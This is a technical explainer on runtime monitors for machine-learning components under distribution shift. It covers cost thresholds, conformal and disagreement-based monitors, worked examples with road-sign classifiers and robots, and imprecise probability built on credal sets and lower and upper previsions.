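# Imprecise probability and conservative alarm thresholds for monitoring machine-learning components under distribution shift

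## What a monitor does, and how distribution shift causes missed alarms

A runtime monitor runs alongside a deployed machine-learning model, estimates the risk that the model will fail, and raises an alarm when that risk looks too high. Engineers attach monitors to models that drive cars or read medical scans because testing before release can't cover every situation such a model will meet. Most monitors express the risk as a single number. Imprecise probability, a branch of probability theory, replaces that number with two, the lowest and highest risk across a set of probability distributions that fit the available evidence. A monitor that bases its alarm on the higher number will usually miss fewer failures, but it will also raise more false alarms.

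### From the camera to the fallback

A car might use a classifier to read speed-limit signs. The classifier, which is the component being monitored, receives a camera image and returns a label such as "80 km/h". The monitor receives the same image, often with the classifier's output, and computes a risk of failure. If the risk exceeds a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm, which triggers a fallback: the car slows down, stops or hands control to a human. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, describes the same basic arrangement across the field.

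Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, built a monitor for this kind of classifier. Their classifier identified 98% of its 4,110 test signs correctly. They then applied haze and blur to the test images, at five strengths each including zero, and measured the classifier's accuracy on each of the 25 resulting versions of the test set. Above 70% accuracy, the car may drive normally. Between 70% and 40%, its top speed is limited, and below 40% it hands over control or stops. Fifteen versions fell in the top band, seven in the middle and three at the bottom. They trained a second neural network to predict the band from an image alone, and it was correct for 92% of the held-out images. Those images had the same haze and blur as the training images, so the 92% is little evidence of how well the network would handle glare or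 snow.

The fallback can also be risky. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) points out that handing over to a driver is hazardous when a fast reaction is needed, and that emergency braking may be unsafe on a highway.

A monitor can estimate the probability that the component will misread a particular sign, given its image, which matters for the next second of driving. It can also estimate a failure rate, the share of signs the component misreads across all the images the car now meets. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines this rate as an expected loss and compares its current value with its value under the original conditions. An alarm about the rate is a reason to stop the deployment or retrain the component, which is slower and more expensive than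 easing off the accelerator.

Rates also take time to judge. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026), detectors found a changed distribution more often as the window of images grew. The two tasks can overlap, though. Vardal and colleagues' monitor uses one image to predict an accuracy over thousands. They suggest that on a continuous video stream, a monitor could wait for several high-risk images before warning, because one misreading may not affect the car.

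### Missed alarms and false alarms

A missed alarm occurs when the component fails, or its risk is above the tolerated level, and the monitor raises no alarm. A false alarm occurs when the monitor raises an alarm although the component is working acceptably. An alarm that the risk justified can still look false when judged by the outcome, because a component with a 30% chance of misreading a sign will read it correctly most of the time.

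An alarm that comes too late also counts as missed. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a summary by the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, identifies nine crashes, one of them fatal, involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone. The cars have a degradation detector, which is meant to detect poor visibility and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the detector either did not register common conditions such as glare or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. According to Tesla's own analysis, a later update to the detector might have made a difference in three of the nine. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July letter to Tesla, adds that the drivers may not have realised that conditions had impaired the system. The investigation was still open at that point. Nine crashes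 among some 2.4 million vehicles do not give a rate of missed alarms, because they do not show how often the detector worked.

Any monitor with an adjustable threshold can trade missed failures for false alarms, or the reverse. The ROC curve shows this trade-off by plotting the share of failures detected against the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound inputs that set off an alarm. The area under the curve, or AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen failing input gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen sound one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every risk estimate leaves it unchanged, but a monitor with its threshold at 0.05 would then miss every failure it used to score between 0.05 and 0.10.

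### The cost threshold

Where the threshold belongs depends on what the two errors cost. Write *p* for the probability that the component fails on the present image, *F* for the cost of a false alarm and *M* for the cost of a missed one, and let correct decisions cost nothing. An alarm is a waste with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. Silence goes wrong with probability *p*, so its expected cost is *pM*. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

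(1 − *p*)*F* < *pM*, which rearranges to *p* > *t*, where *t* = *F* / (*F* + *M*).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the derivation for classification in general. If a missed alarm is 19 times as bad as a false one for the road-sign classifier, the threshold is *t* = 1/(1 + 19) = 0.05. At that risk, the classifier still reads 19 out of 20 signs correctly, and raising an alarm has the same expected loss as staying silent, 0.95 times the loss from a false alarm. The monitor should raise an alarm at any higher risk.

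Elkan's full version also allows correct decisions to carry a loss. If the car loses one unit of time whenever it slows down, justified or not, the threshold moves to 1/19, or about 0.053, so the simplification makes little difference here. Assigning the same loss to every false alarm is more doubtful, because too many alerts can lead engineers to ignore or disable their monitors, and a disabled monitor misses everything. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) describes this alarm fatigue, and Vardal and colleagues also warn of it.

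The best point on the ROC curve also depends on how often the component fails. Suppose one threshold detects 80% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 10%, and a lower one detects 95% with a false-alarm rate of 25%. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a missed alarm as a loss of 19, the total losses per 1,000 signs are as follows.

| Component's failure rate | Threshold | Missed alarms | False alarms | Total cost |
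|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | higher | 4 | 98 | 174 |
| 2% | lower | 1 | 245 | 264 |
| 10% | higher | 20 | 90 | 470 |
| 10% | lower | 5 | 225 | 320 |

The lower threshold is conservative in the sense that it accepts more false alarms to have fewer missed ones. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), which deals with cybersecurity alerts, uses the word in the same way for a rule that escalates uncertain cases just below the threshold. (Statisticians often use it in the opposite sense, for a test that gives fewer false alarms than its nominal rate.) The conservative setting is not worth its extra false alarms at a failure rate of 2%, but it is clearly the better choice at 10%. An engineer who tuned the monitor at 2% cannot tell from the tuning data that the rate has since gone up.

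### How the data change

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the training or calibration data and that of the deployment data. The joint distribution of inputs *x* and correct labels *y* factorises in two ways, P(*x*, *y*) = P(*y*|*x*)P(*x*) = P(*x*|*y*)P(*y*). *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) classifies shifts by which factor changes.

- **Covariate shift:** P(*x*) changes and P(*y*|*x*) does not. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and now works at night.
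- **Label shift:** P(*y*) changes and P(*x*|*y*) does not. A car moves from town to motorway, where 120 km/h signs are common and 30 km/h signs rare, though each sign looks just as it did.
- **Concept shift:** P(*y*|*x*) changes and P(*x*) does not. The authorities give an existing sign a new meaning, so the picture is the same and the right answer is different.

Much research on monitoring concentrates on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, deciding whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. To take another of Hodge and colleagues' examples, a Chinese traffic sign is OOD for a car developed for the European market. But whether an input is OOD is only a proxy for whether it is dangerous. As Ferreira and colleagues stress, some OOD inputs are harmless and some in-distribution inputs are dangerous. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues,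 2025) describes a web shop where a sudden drop in visits by younger users triggers a drift alert. The alert is a false alarm if the cause is a marketing campaign aimed at older customers, but not if a rival's sale has changed how younger customers behave.

Missed alarms occur when the component's risk rises and the monitor's estimate of it lags behind. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) measured this lag by testing image classifiers on subtypes absent from their training data, as a new breed might be for a dog detector. On three of the four datasets, accuracy fell by 29 to 40 points, while confidence, the probability a classifier assigns to its own answer, fell by only 2 to 16. A monitor that estimates the risk of failure as one minus the confidence would have registered only a fraction of the drop in accuracy.

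Some shifts cannot be detected from the inputs alone. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which proposes a shift detector for models of tabular data, lists concept shift as undetectable without labels from deployment. Its own test works on input features and does not cover pure label shift either. Labels would show whether such shifts had occurred, but Naveed and colleagues note that they are often missing at runtime.

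Elkan's paper also contains a theorem that shows how much a shift in the base rate can change a single probability estimate. Here the label is whether the component fails on an image. Suppose failures made up 2% of the calibration data, and the monitor gives a hazy image a failure probability of 0.03. In deployment, failures make up 10%, but the images the component fails on and the images it handles correctly each have the same distribution as before. Bayes' rule then multiplies the odds of failure by the ratio of the new base odds to the old, (0.10/0.90)/(0.02/0.98), or about 5.4. The odds for the hazy image rise from 0.031 to 0.168, and its probability of failure from 0.03 to 0.144. The monitor still reports 0.03 and raises no alarm, although the expected loss is now 2.7 without an alarm and 0.86 with one.

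### Randomness and ignorance

Correcting the 0.03 was easy because the example gave the new failure rate. In practice the engineer does not know that rate, and not knowing it is a different kind of uncertainty from the chance that the classifier will mislabel a particular sign.

Some hazy images of a "60" could equally well be an "80". Researchers call this uncertainty aleatoric, and *JUCAL* (2026) describes it as uncertainty that even someone with perfect knowledge of P(*y*|*x*) would face. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of that distribution, and more or better data can reduce it. Whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic depends on the model in use. A coin toss counts as random, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance,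 which would make the uncertainty epistemic.

Uncertainty about a failure rate is epistemic, even though the failures are random; *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes this point about estimated rates in general. If the true rate is 5% and failures are independent, a run of 20 signs will have no misreadings 36% of the time, so a clean run of that length is weak evidence of safety. A run of 100 will be clean only 0.6% of the time. But the signs have to come from the distribution whose failure rate we want to know. Ten thousand daytime images give a precise estimate of the daytime failure rate but may leave the night-time rate about as uncertain as it was before.

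### What an interval would have to add

The threshold *t* depends only on the costs, and it is the right threshold only if *p* is correct. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) states that a fixed cost threshold no longer guarantees the error rates when the probabilities are overconfident or badly calibrated. This raises the question of whether an interval helps when the probability compared with 0.05 was learned on other data.

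Suppose the engineer knows only that the failure rate in deployment is between 2% and 10%. The hazy image then has a failure probability between 0.03 and 0.144. The upper value exceeds *t*, so the monitor raises the alarm that it missed with the single estimate. But the same rule raises an alarm for every image with an original estimate above roughly 0.01. If no shift has taken place, the alarms for images with estimates between 0.01 and 0.05 cause more loss than they prevent.

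Lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.01 would have produced exactly those alarms without an interval. In this example the upper value rises with the original estimate, so ranking the images by either value gives the same order and the same ROC curve. The interval only provides a reason for choosing 0.01. To detect more failures at the same false-alarm rate, the interval's width has to vary between images, and it has to be wider for failures that the original estimate ranks too low. Credal sets (sets of distributions) and the interval-valued Markov models of *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) are two ways of producing such intervals.

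There is also a reasonable case for not using intervals. Expected cost is linear in *p*, so anyone willing to weight the possible failure rates can compare their weighted average with *t*. If the only possible rates are 2% and 10%, a weight of about 0.18 on the higher rate is enough to justify the alarm for the hazy image. Those who favor intervals doubt that anyone facing conditions absent from the data has good grounds for choosing 0.18 over 0.1 or 0.5.

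## Monitors that act on a single risk estimate

Monitors that don't use intervals differ in the data they need beforehand and in what can be proved about their errors.

### A score cut at a quantile

The simplest design uses a score that tends to be higher when the classifier is wrong, such as one minus the confidence, or the distance from an image's internal representation to the nearest one in the training data, a common OOD score. The engineer collects the scores of held-out images that the classifier labels correctly, then sets the threshold so that few of them exceed it. With 99 held-out scores and a target of 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest. A new correctly labelled image from the same distribution is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold. This argument is the core of conformal prediction, a family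 of methods that set thresholds and error margins by ranking held-out data. The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the old and new scores is equally probable.

The threshold is calculated from correct outputs alone, so it limits false alarms but not missed failures. Suppose the scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and their mean is 0 for correct outputs and 2 for failures. A threshold of 1.645 gives a false-alarm rate of 5%. It misses the failures that score lower, which are Φ(1.645 − 2) = 36% of them, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Now suppose a new kind of glare makes the classifier misread signs with more confidence, which lowers the mean score of failures to 1. The monitor then misses Φ(1.645 − 1) = 74% of failures, while its false-alarm rate is still 5%.

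Without labels, the engineer sees only the total number of alarms and can't tell which are false. If the classifier fails on 2% of images, the total falls from 62 alarms per 1,000 images to 54, even though the monitor has become worse. If the failure rate also rises to 5.6%, the total returns to 62, but missed failures have risen from 7 to 42 per 1,000 images. The average score over all images rises from 0.040 to 0.056, but that difference would reach two standard errors only after about 16,000 independent images.

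Real scores vary widely in how well they separate shifted inputs from ordinary ones. Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems*, tested six out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors on five image datasets. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of shifted images detected and the share of ordinary images passed. Guessing gives 0.5. The confidence score reached 0.90 on NICO++, a collection of photographs sorted by setting, but only 0.52 on Office-Home, which mixes photographs with clip art. The nearest-neighbour distance did best on wildlife camera images, with 0.89. No detector exceeded 0.61 on Office-Home. An engineer has to pick a score before knowing which shift will occur. Some researchers also object that detecting OOD inputs is the wrong task.

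### From scores to failure probabilities

A score of 1.645 can't be compared with a cost threshold. For that the engineer needs a probability of failure, and therefore held-out data with labels, including some failures. A common method fits a logistic curve that converts scores into probabilities. In the normal example this curve has exactly the right shape. If π is the failure rate, μ the mean score of failures and *s* the score of the present image, Bayes' rule gives

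log [*p* / (1 − *p*)] = log [π / (1 − π)] + μ*s* − μ²/2.

With π = 0.02 and μ = 2, a score of 1.645 means a failure probability of 0.069. The cost threshold *t* = 0.05 corresponds to a score of 1.47, so the 5% quantile is slightly too high for these costs. Setting the alarm at 1.47 misses 30% of failures and has a 7% false alarm rate.

Good calibration means that about 5% of the images with a reported probability of 0.05 turn out to be failures. This holds on average over the calibration distribution, and a shift can change both π and μ. When μ falls from 2 to 1, the old curve overstates the risk of images that score above 1.5 and understates the risk of those that score below it. An image with a score of 0 gets a probability of 0.003, although its true probability of failure is now 0.012. The error would have to be much larger to push that image over the cost threshold, but there are many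 such images, and they contain a large share of the missed failures.

### Training a monitor on degraded images

If the calibration data lack bad weather, an engineer can simulate it. Vardal and colleagues used haze and blur to approximate fog, rain and grease on the lens. Their haze transformation mixes each pixel *x* with a fixed color *C*, giving (1 − ε)*x* + ε*C*, where ε sets the strength. The blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbors. After looking at the first results, they reduced the maximum strengths to keep the images realistic. All combinations gave 102,750 images, which they used to train and test the neural network that predicts the accuracy band.

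Each image was labelled by the classifier's accuracy under that image's conditions. If the classifier was right on 60% of signs at a certain strength of haze and blur, every sign at that strength went into the middle band, including the ones it read correctly.

The monitor's 92% accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because 15 of the 25 versions of the test set are in the top band, and a monitor that always output "drive normally" would be right 60% of the time. The researchers also shuffled the images before splitting them, so nearly every photograph in the test set appears in the training set at some other strength of haze or blur. The method comes with no guarantee. The top band begins at 70% accuracy, so it allows a failure rate of up to 30%, six times the cost threshold in the road-sign example. Narrower bands would help, but as Vardal and colleagues point out, moving the boundaries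 can increase either the missed risks or the false warnings.

### Estimating the failure rate without labels

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues estimate the component's accuracy over a window of recent images. They start from a simple decomposition. If a share *q* of the images has shifted, and the component's accuracy is *a* on ordinary images and *b* on shifted ones, then

overall accuracy = (1 − *q*)*a* + *qb*.

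The engineer measures *a* and *b* beforehand on labelled data. An OOD detector provides an estimate of *q*, but the share of images it flags, *r*, needs a correction because the detector misses some shifted images and flags some ordinary ones. If *d* is its detection rate on shifted images and *f* is its false-alarm rate on ordinary ones, then *r* = *dq* + *f*(1 − *q*), so *q* = (*r* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*).

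Their wildlife classifier had an accuracy of 0.91 on images from familiar cameras and 0.31 on images from new ones. Suppose a detector with *d* = 0.89 and *f* = 0.11 flags 26.6% of the images. The corrected share is (0.266 − 0.11)/0.78 = 20%, and the estimated accuracy is 0.8 × 0.91 + 0.2 × 0.31 = 0.79. A weaker detector makes the estimate much less stable. At the 0.61 balanced accuracy of the best detector on Office-Home, *d* − *f* is only 0.22, so a one-percentage-point error in *r* becomes a 4.5-point error in *q*.

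To test the method, Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues built streams of images with a known share of shifted batches. The estimated accuracy was typically within 0.01 to 0.1 of the true value. When few batches had shifted, the estimate was usually no better than the accuracy measured on the original validation data. At high shift rates, its error was often at least ten times smaller than that of the validation figure.

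The formula is exact if all its inputs are right, but *b* is a guess about data the component has not yet processed. In the same study, a network that outlines polyps in colonoscopy images had an accuracy of 0.87 on familiar data. On data from three other sources, its accuracy was 0.71, 0.74 and 0.33. An engineer who measured *b* on the first of these sources and then deployed the network on the third would overestimate its accuracy there by 38 percentage points, even with a perfect detector. If only a fifth of the images had shifted, the three values of *b* would give overall accuracies from 0.76 to 0.84, but a point estimate can include only one of them.

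The polyp study also assigned illustrative costs of $635 to a correct detection, $6,735 to a missed polyp and about $1,925 to a manual check. Without alerts from the OOD detector, the system became more expensive than checking every patient manually once about 40% of the data had shifted, while with alerts it stayed cheaper up to about 90%. But the estimated cost of the system without alerts was far below the true cost at high shift rates, so an engineer relying on that estimate would have kept the system running too long.

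### Measuring disagreement between models

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes D3M, a monitor that requires neither labels from deployment nor examples of shifted data. It assumes that models which fit the training data equally well will mostly agree on familiar inputs and may disagree on unfamiliar ones. The last layer of its network produces a probability distribution over the network's outputs, and D3M samples many alternative sets of predictions for the same batch from this distribution. It computes the share of inputs on which each set differs from the deployed model and keeps the largest share. Repeating this on many held-out batches gives a reference distribution. In deployment, D3M computes the same statistic for a new batch and raises an alarm if it exceeds, say, the 90th percentile of the reference values.

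Nguyen and colleagues prove their guarantees for an idealized two-class version of the monitor, which searches every model that fits the training data well enough. If no such model disagrees with the deployed one more on the new data than on the old, the false-alarm rate is at most the chosen level plus a term that shrinks exponentially as the training set grows. If the largest disagreement among these models is higher on the new data, a large enough batch makes detection likely. But if one of them already disagrees with the deployed model on the old data as much as any of them does on the new data, the largest disagreement does not rise, and the detection rate stays near the false-alarm level however many inputs the monitor receives. This failure is less likely when the deployed model is more accurate.

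The proof that more disagreement means lower accuracy has a gap. It assumes that the correct labelling rule has not changed, which excludes concept shift. It also assumes that the total variation distance between the old and new input distributions, the largest difference in the probability of any event, is at most κ. According to the theorem, accuracy has fallen if disagreement rises by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is the models' error on the old data. But disagreement between two models is itself an event, so its probability can rise by at most κ, and the condition never holds when there is a shift. The opposite direction is sound. If accuracy falls and the correct labelling rule is among the candidates, at least one candidate disagrees more than before. An alarm from D3M is therefore evidence of a harmful shift, but the theorem doesn't prove that one has occurred.

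The experiments suggest that the signal is useful when the batch is big enough. With a target of 10% false alarms, D3M detected the lower accuracy on tissue slides from other hospitals in 89% of trials with ten images and 99% with fifty. On CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected version of a standard image test set, the rates were 40% and 74%. On heart-disease records from other hospitals, the rate with fifty patients was 69%, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between runs. With batches of fifty, an older method, Detectron, had higher detection rates on both CIFAR-10.1 and the heart data, but it needs the original training data and further training during deployment.

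D3M also correctly raised few alarms on hospital records from successive half-years, where the model's accuracy hardly changed. When the researchers trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and mixed other age groups into the test data, accuracy dropped and D3M raised alarms. A plain OOD detector could easily have raised alarms in both cases.

### Thresholds from successful robot runs

A robot's monitor checks the risk at every step, and each check can raise a false alarm. With a 5% false-alarm rate per step and 100 independent steps, 99.4% of successful runs would contain at least one false alarm. The steps of a real run depend on one another, so the true figure would be lower, but the threshold still has to account for the whole run.

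*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) monitors robots that act on camera images and written instructions. A small recurrent network takes the robot policy's internal representations of the actions so far and outputs a failure score between 0 and 1. It learns from whole runs labelled only as successes or failures. Training pushes the highest score in a failed run above the highest in a successful one. Within a failed run, it also raises scores after the sharpest jump and lowers those before it.

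The threshold at each step is the average score of held-out successful runs at that step plus a margin. Conformal prediction sets the margins so that, if a new successful run is exchangeable with the held-out ones, the probability of any alarm during the run is at most a chosen level α. The bound does not limit how often the monitor misses failures. A monitor that raised an alarm at random in 15% of runs, regardless of what the robot did, would satisfy it for α = 0.15.

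Experiments are therefore needed to find out how many failures the monitor catches. Park and colleagues averaged their results over α = 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25. With the robot policy OpenVLA on simulated household tasks, the learned monitor's balanced accuracy was 85% on tasks from the training data and 83% on new ones. Under the same protocol, an OOD score based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a representation lies from the training data relative to their spread, fell from 67% to 51%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The learned monitor's accuracy dropped more on another set of simulated tasks with a different policy, from 86% to 71%.

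*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) combines a score that estimates the risk from the current camera image with one that predicts the risk after the robot's next proposed actions. Each score has its own threshold, set from held-out successful runs, and either can raise the alarm. If each threshold allows false alarms in 10% of successful runs, the pair may produce them in up to 20%. Balanced accuracy averaged 0.80 over four simulated settings and was about the same over three tasks on a real robot. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, a balanced accuracy of 0.80 would mean missing 30% of failures. The main benefit of combining the scores is earlier alarms. In the OpenVLA test, the first alarm in a failed run came on average a third of the way through, compared with 45% for the current-image score alone and 41% for the prediction alone, with missed failures counted as 100%.

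### Lower thresholds, fresh labels and retraining

Ordinary remedies can also reduce the 74% miss rate in the normal example, so it is a weaker argument for intervals than it seems. The simplest remedy is to lower the threshold.

| Score threshold | False alarms | Missed before the shift | Missed after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.645 | 5% | 36% | 74% |
| 1.47 | 7% | 30% | 68% |
| 0.645 | 26% | 9% | 36% |
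| 0.38 | 35% | 5% | 27% |

Lowering the threshold to 0.645 brings the share of missed failures back to 36%, but causes false alarms on about a quarter of the correct outputs. If the failure rate is still 2%, recalibrating on fresh labels would set the threshold at 1.45, almost exactly where it was. The monitor would still miss two-thirds of failures, because the extra false alarms from a lower threshold would outweigh the benefit of catching more failures. If the rate has risen to 5.6%, recalibration lowers the threshold to 0.38. Counting a false alarm as a loss of 1 and a missed failure as a loss of 19, this reduces the total loss per 1,000 images from 795 at the old threshold to 618.

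A modest number of labels can be enough to reveal the problem. Among 1,000 randomly chosen images with a 2% failure rate, the engineer would expect about 20 failures and would find that the monitor had missed about 15 of them instead of 7. Sequential tests can run this check continuously as labels arrive. The sample has to be random, because labelling only the images that raised an alarm takes less work but can never reveal a missed failure.

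In the example, the shift lowers the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.76, and restoring it takes a better score, because recalibration can't. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) compares retraining with several kinds of safety margin. In its simulation, a race car steers through a corridor using 21 laser range readings. The monitor predicts the car's path over the next five steps and raises an alarm if that path comes within 0.3 meters of a wall. The conformal versions subtract a margin based on earlier prediction errors from the predicted clearance. The adaptive version keeps adjusting this margin as it observes new errors. These were the results with five laser readings missing.

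| Monitor | Dangerous approaches detected | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Point prediction | 48% | 100% |
| Fixed conformal margin | 56% | 85% |
| Conformal margin for a bounded shift | 45% | 87% |
| Adaptive conformal margin | 56% | 92% |
| Adaptive margin and retraining | 94% | 76% |

The adaptive margin added 8 percentage points to the detection rate, and retraining the path predictor on its own large errors added another 38. When Lin and colleagues added strong noise to the laser readings, the adaptive margin contributed more. It alone raised detection from 79% to 96%, but the share of correct alarms fell from 97% to 61%. Retraining raised that share to 79%. It also improved detection for the monitor that used point predictions, so a comparison is unfair if it gives fresh data only to the method with margins.

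The adaptive margin's guarantee holds under any shift, but only as an average over time. At Lin and colleagues' settings, the share of steps in which the prediction error exceeds the margin is at most 10% plus 21 divided by the number of steps. For 200 steps, that limit is 20.5%, or 41 steps, which could all fall at the same sharp corner. The method also depends on quick feedback. The car can measure its actual distance from the wall five steps after each prediction, but a car that misreads a speed-limit sign may never get feedback on the error.

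Without such feedback, the engineer in the normal example can't tell whether the right threshold is 1.45 or 0.38. An interval method that detects 64% of failures after the shift does better than a threshold of 0.645 only if its false alarm rate on the same data is below 26%.

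## Lower and upper probabilities and sets of distributions

An interval for the risk of failure comes from a set of probability distributions that the engineer regards as possible. Suppose the engineer tested the road-sign classifier through three kinds of camera lens and found failure rates of 0.01 with a clean lens, 0.03 with a greasy one and 0.08 with a scratched one. After two years on the road the cars have lenses of all three kinds, but nobody has inspected them, and the monitor can't tell the condition of a lens from its images. If *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ are the shares of signs that the classifier reads through clean, greasy and scratched lenses, the probability that it misreads the next sign is

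*p* = 0.01*w*₁ + 0.03*w*₂ + 0.08*w*₃.

The engineer knows only that the shares add up to 1, so *p* could be as low as 0.01, if every lens is clean, or as high as 0.08, if every lens has scratches. The plain average of the three rates is 0.04. With the cost threshold at 0.05, a monitor raises an alarm if it uses the upper value but not if it uses the average.

### Credal sets and their bounds

Each choice of shares defines a probability distribution over six outcomes, since the lens has one of three conditions and the classifier either misreads the sign or doesn't. Together these distributions form a credal set, a term from the philosopher Isaac Levi. A credal set is convex, which means it contains every weighted average of its members: if *p* and *q* belong to it, so does λ*p* + (1 − λ)*q* for any λ between 0 and 1. It is also closed, which means it includes its boundary, such as the case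 where every lens is clean. Levi wanted convexity because someone torn between two distributions shouldn't rule out any compromise between them, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* notes that he never made it very clear why the compromises have to be weighted averages.

The lower probability *L* of an event *A* is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and the upper probability *U* is the largest:

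*L*(*A*) = min *p*(*A*), *U*(*A*) = max *p*(*A*).

Lower and upper expectations, which much of the literature calls previsions, work the same way but bound the expected value of a numerical quantity *f*, such as a loss, instead of the probability of an event. Lower and upper probabilities are the special case where *f* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

The upper probability of failure always equals one minus the lower probability of no failure. Under each single distribution, the two probabilities add up to 1, so the distribution that makes failure most probable is also the one that makes a correct reading least probable:

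*U*(failure) = max [1 − *p*(no failure)] = 1 − min *p*(no failure) = 1 − *L*(no failure).

For the lenses, the upper probability of failure is 1 − 0.92 = 0.08. The lower probabilities, 0.01 for failure and 0.92 for a correct reading, add up to 0.93, and the missing 0.07 is the width of the interval. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) interprets this gap as the degree to which the evidence leaves the event's probability undetermined. With a single distribution, the gap is always zero. The width here comes from uncertainty about how common each kind of lens is, so it doesn't measure how little data the engineer has. A million more test images of each kind would leave it at 0.07.

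The lower and upper probabilities of failure are enough when all that matters is whether a component fails. But if failures differ in severity, lower and upper probabilities can leave out information that affects the expected loss. For example, two fleets might each have three possible lens conditions in unknown proportions, with a loss of 1 for a minor misreading and 2 for a dangerous one.

| Fleet and condition | Minor misreadings | Dangerous misreadings | Expected loss |
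|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | 1% | 2% | 0.05 |
| A, second | 3% | 1% | 0.05 |
| A, third | 2% | 3% | 0.08 |
| B, first | 2% | 1% | 0.04 |
| B, second | 3% | 2% | 0.07 |
| B, third | 1% | 3% | 0.07 |

In both fleets, the probabilities of a minor misreading and of a dangerous one are each between 0.01 and 0.03, and the probability of any misreading is between 0.03 and 0.05. But the expected loss is between 0.05 and 0.08 in fleet A and between 0.04 and 0.07 in fleet B. An engineer who stored only the probability bounds could not tell the fleets apart. In *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, Miranda gives this as the reason the theory starts from expectations. This problem does not arise with a single distribution, because its probabilities determine all its expectations.

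### Why the extreme points are enough

A credal set usually contains infinitely many distributions, but the engineer rarely has to check more than a few. The extreme points of the set are the members that are not weighted averages of other members. For the lenses, these are the three distributions in which all lenses have the same condition. Every other distribution in the set is a weighted average of these three, and its expected loss is the same weighted average of their expected losses. It therefore lies between the smallest and largest of those three losses, which are the lower and upper expectations over the whole set.

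Now suppose repair records show that at most 30% of signs are read through scratched lenses. The set of distributions shrinks to one with four extreme points.

| Clean | Greasy | Scratched | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.010 |
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.030 |
| 70% | 0% | 30% | 0.031 |
| 0% | 70% | 30% | 0.045 |

The upper probability falls from 0.08 to 0.045, below the cost threshold, so this one fact about the fleet is enough to prevent the alarm. With dozens of conditions and constraints, the number of extreme points can become very large, but linear programming can still find the bounds without listing them all. Even so, *Moving Beyond Sets of Probabilities* (Wheeler, 2021) identifies the complexity of the theory's calculations as its traditional problem.

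By the same argument, the three distributions have the same lower and upper expectations as the full set of their mixtures, so requiring convexity does not change these bounds. But mixing distributions can destroy independence. Suppose that each car keeps its lens, and that with a given lens, misreadings of successive signs are independent. The probability of two misreadings in a row is 0.01² = 0.0001 with a clean lens and 0.08² = 0.0064 with a scratched one. An even mixture of the two conditions gives 0.00325, whereas independent misreadings at the average rate of 0.045 would give only 0.0020. The mixture gives the correct probability for a randomly chosen car, because a first misreading makes it more likely that the lens is scratched. An engineer who wants the set to contain only distributions with independent misreadings therefore has to give up convexity.

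### Prices for bets

The theory's consistency rules come from betting. Bruno de Finetti, a founder of subjective probability, assumed that a rational person has one fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if the classifier misreads the next sign and nothing otherwise. They would either buy or sell the ticket at that price, which is their probability of a misreading. Cedric Smith also tested beliefs by the odds at which people would bet, but he let the probabilities lie within intervals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix*, his 1961 paper allowed the buying and selling prices to differ. In a related theory, Leonard Savage had derived exact probabilities from rules for consistent preferences. Smith (1977), in *The Analogy between Decision and Inference*, recalled that the 1961 paper had relaxed Savage's assumptions without changing the results much.

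Peter Walley built a full theory of statistics on this idea in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991). In Walley's theory, the lower probability is the highest price a person will pay for the ticket, and the upper probability is the lowest price at which they will sell it. At prices in between, they may do neither. Strictly, the two prices are limits, and the person may decline to trade at exactly those prices.

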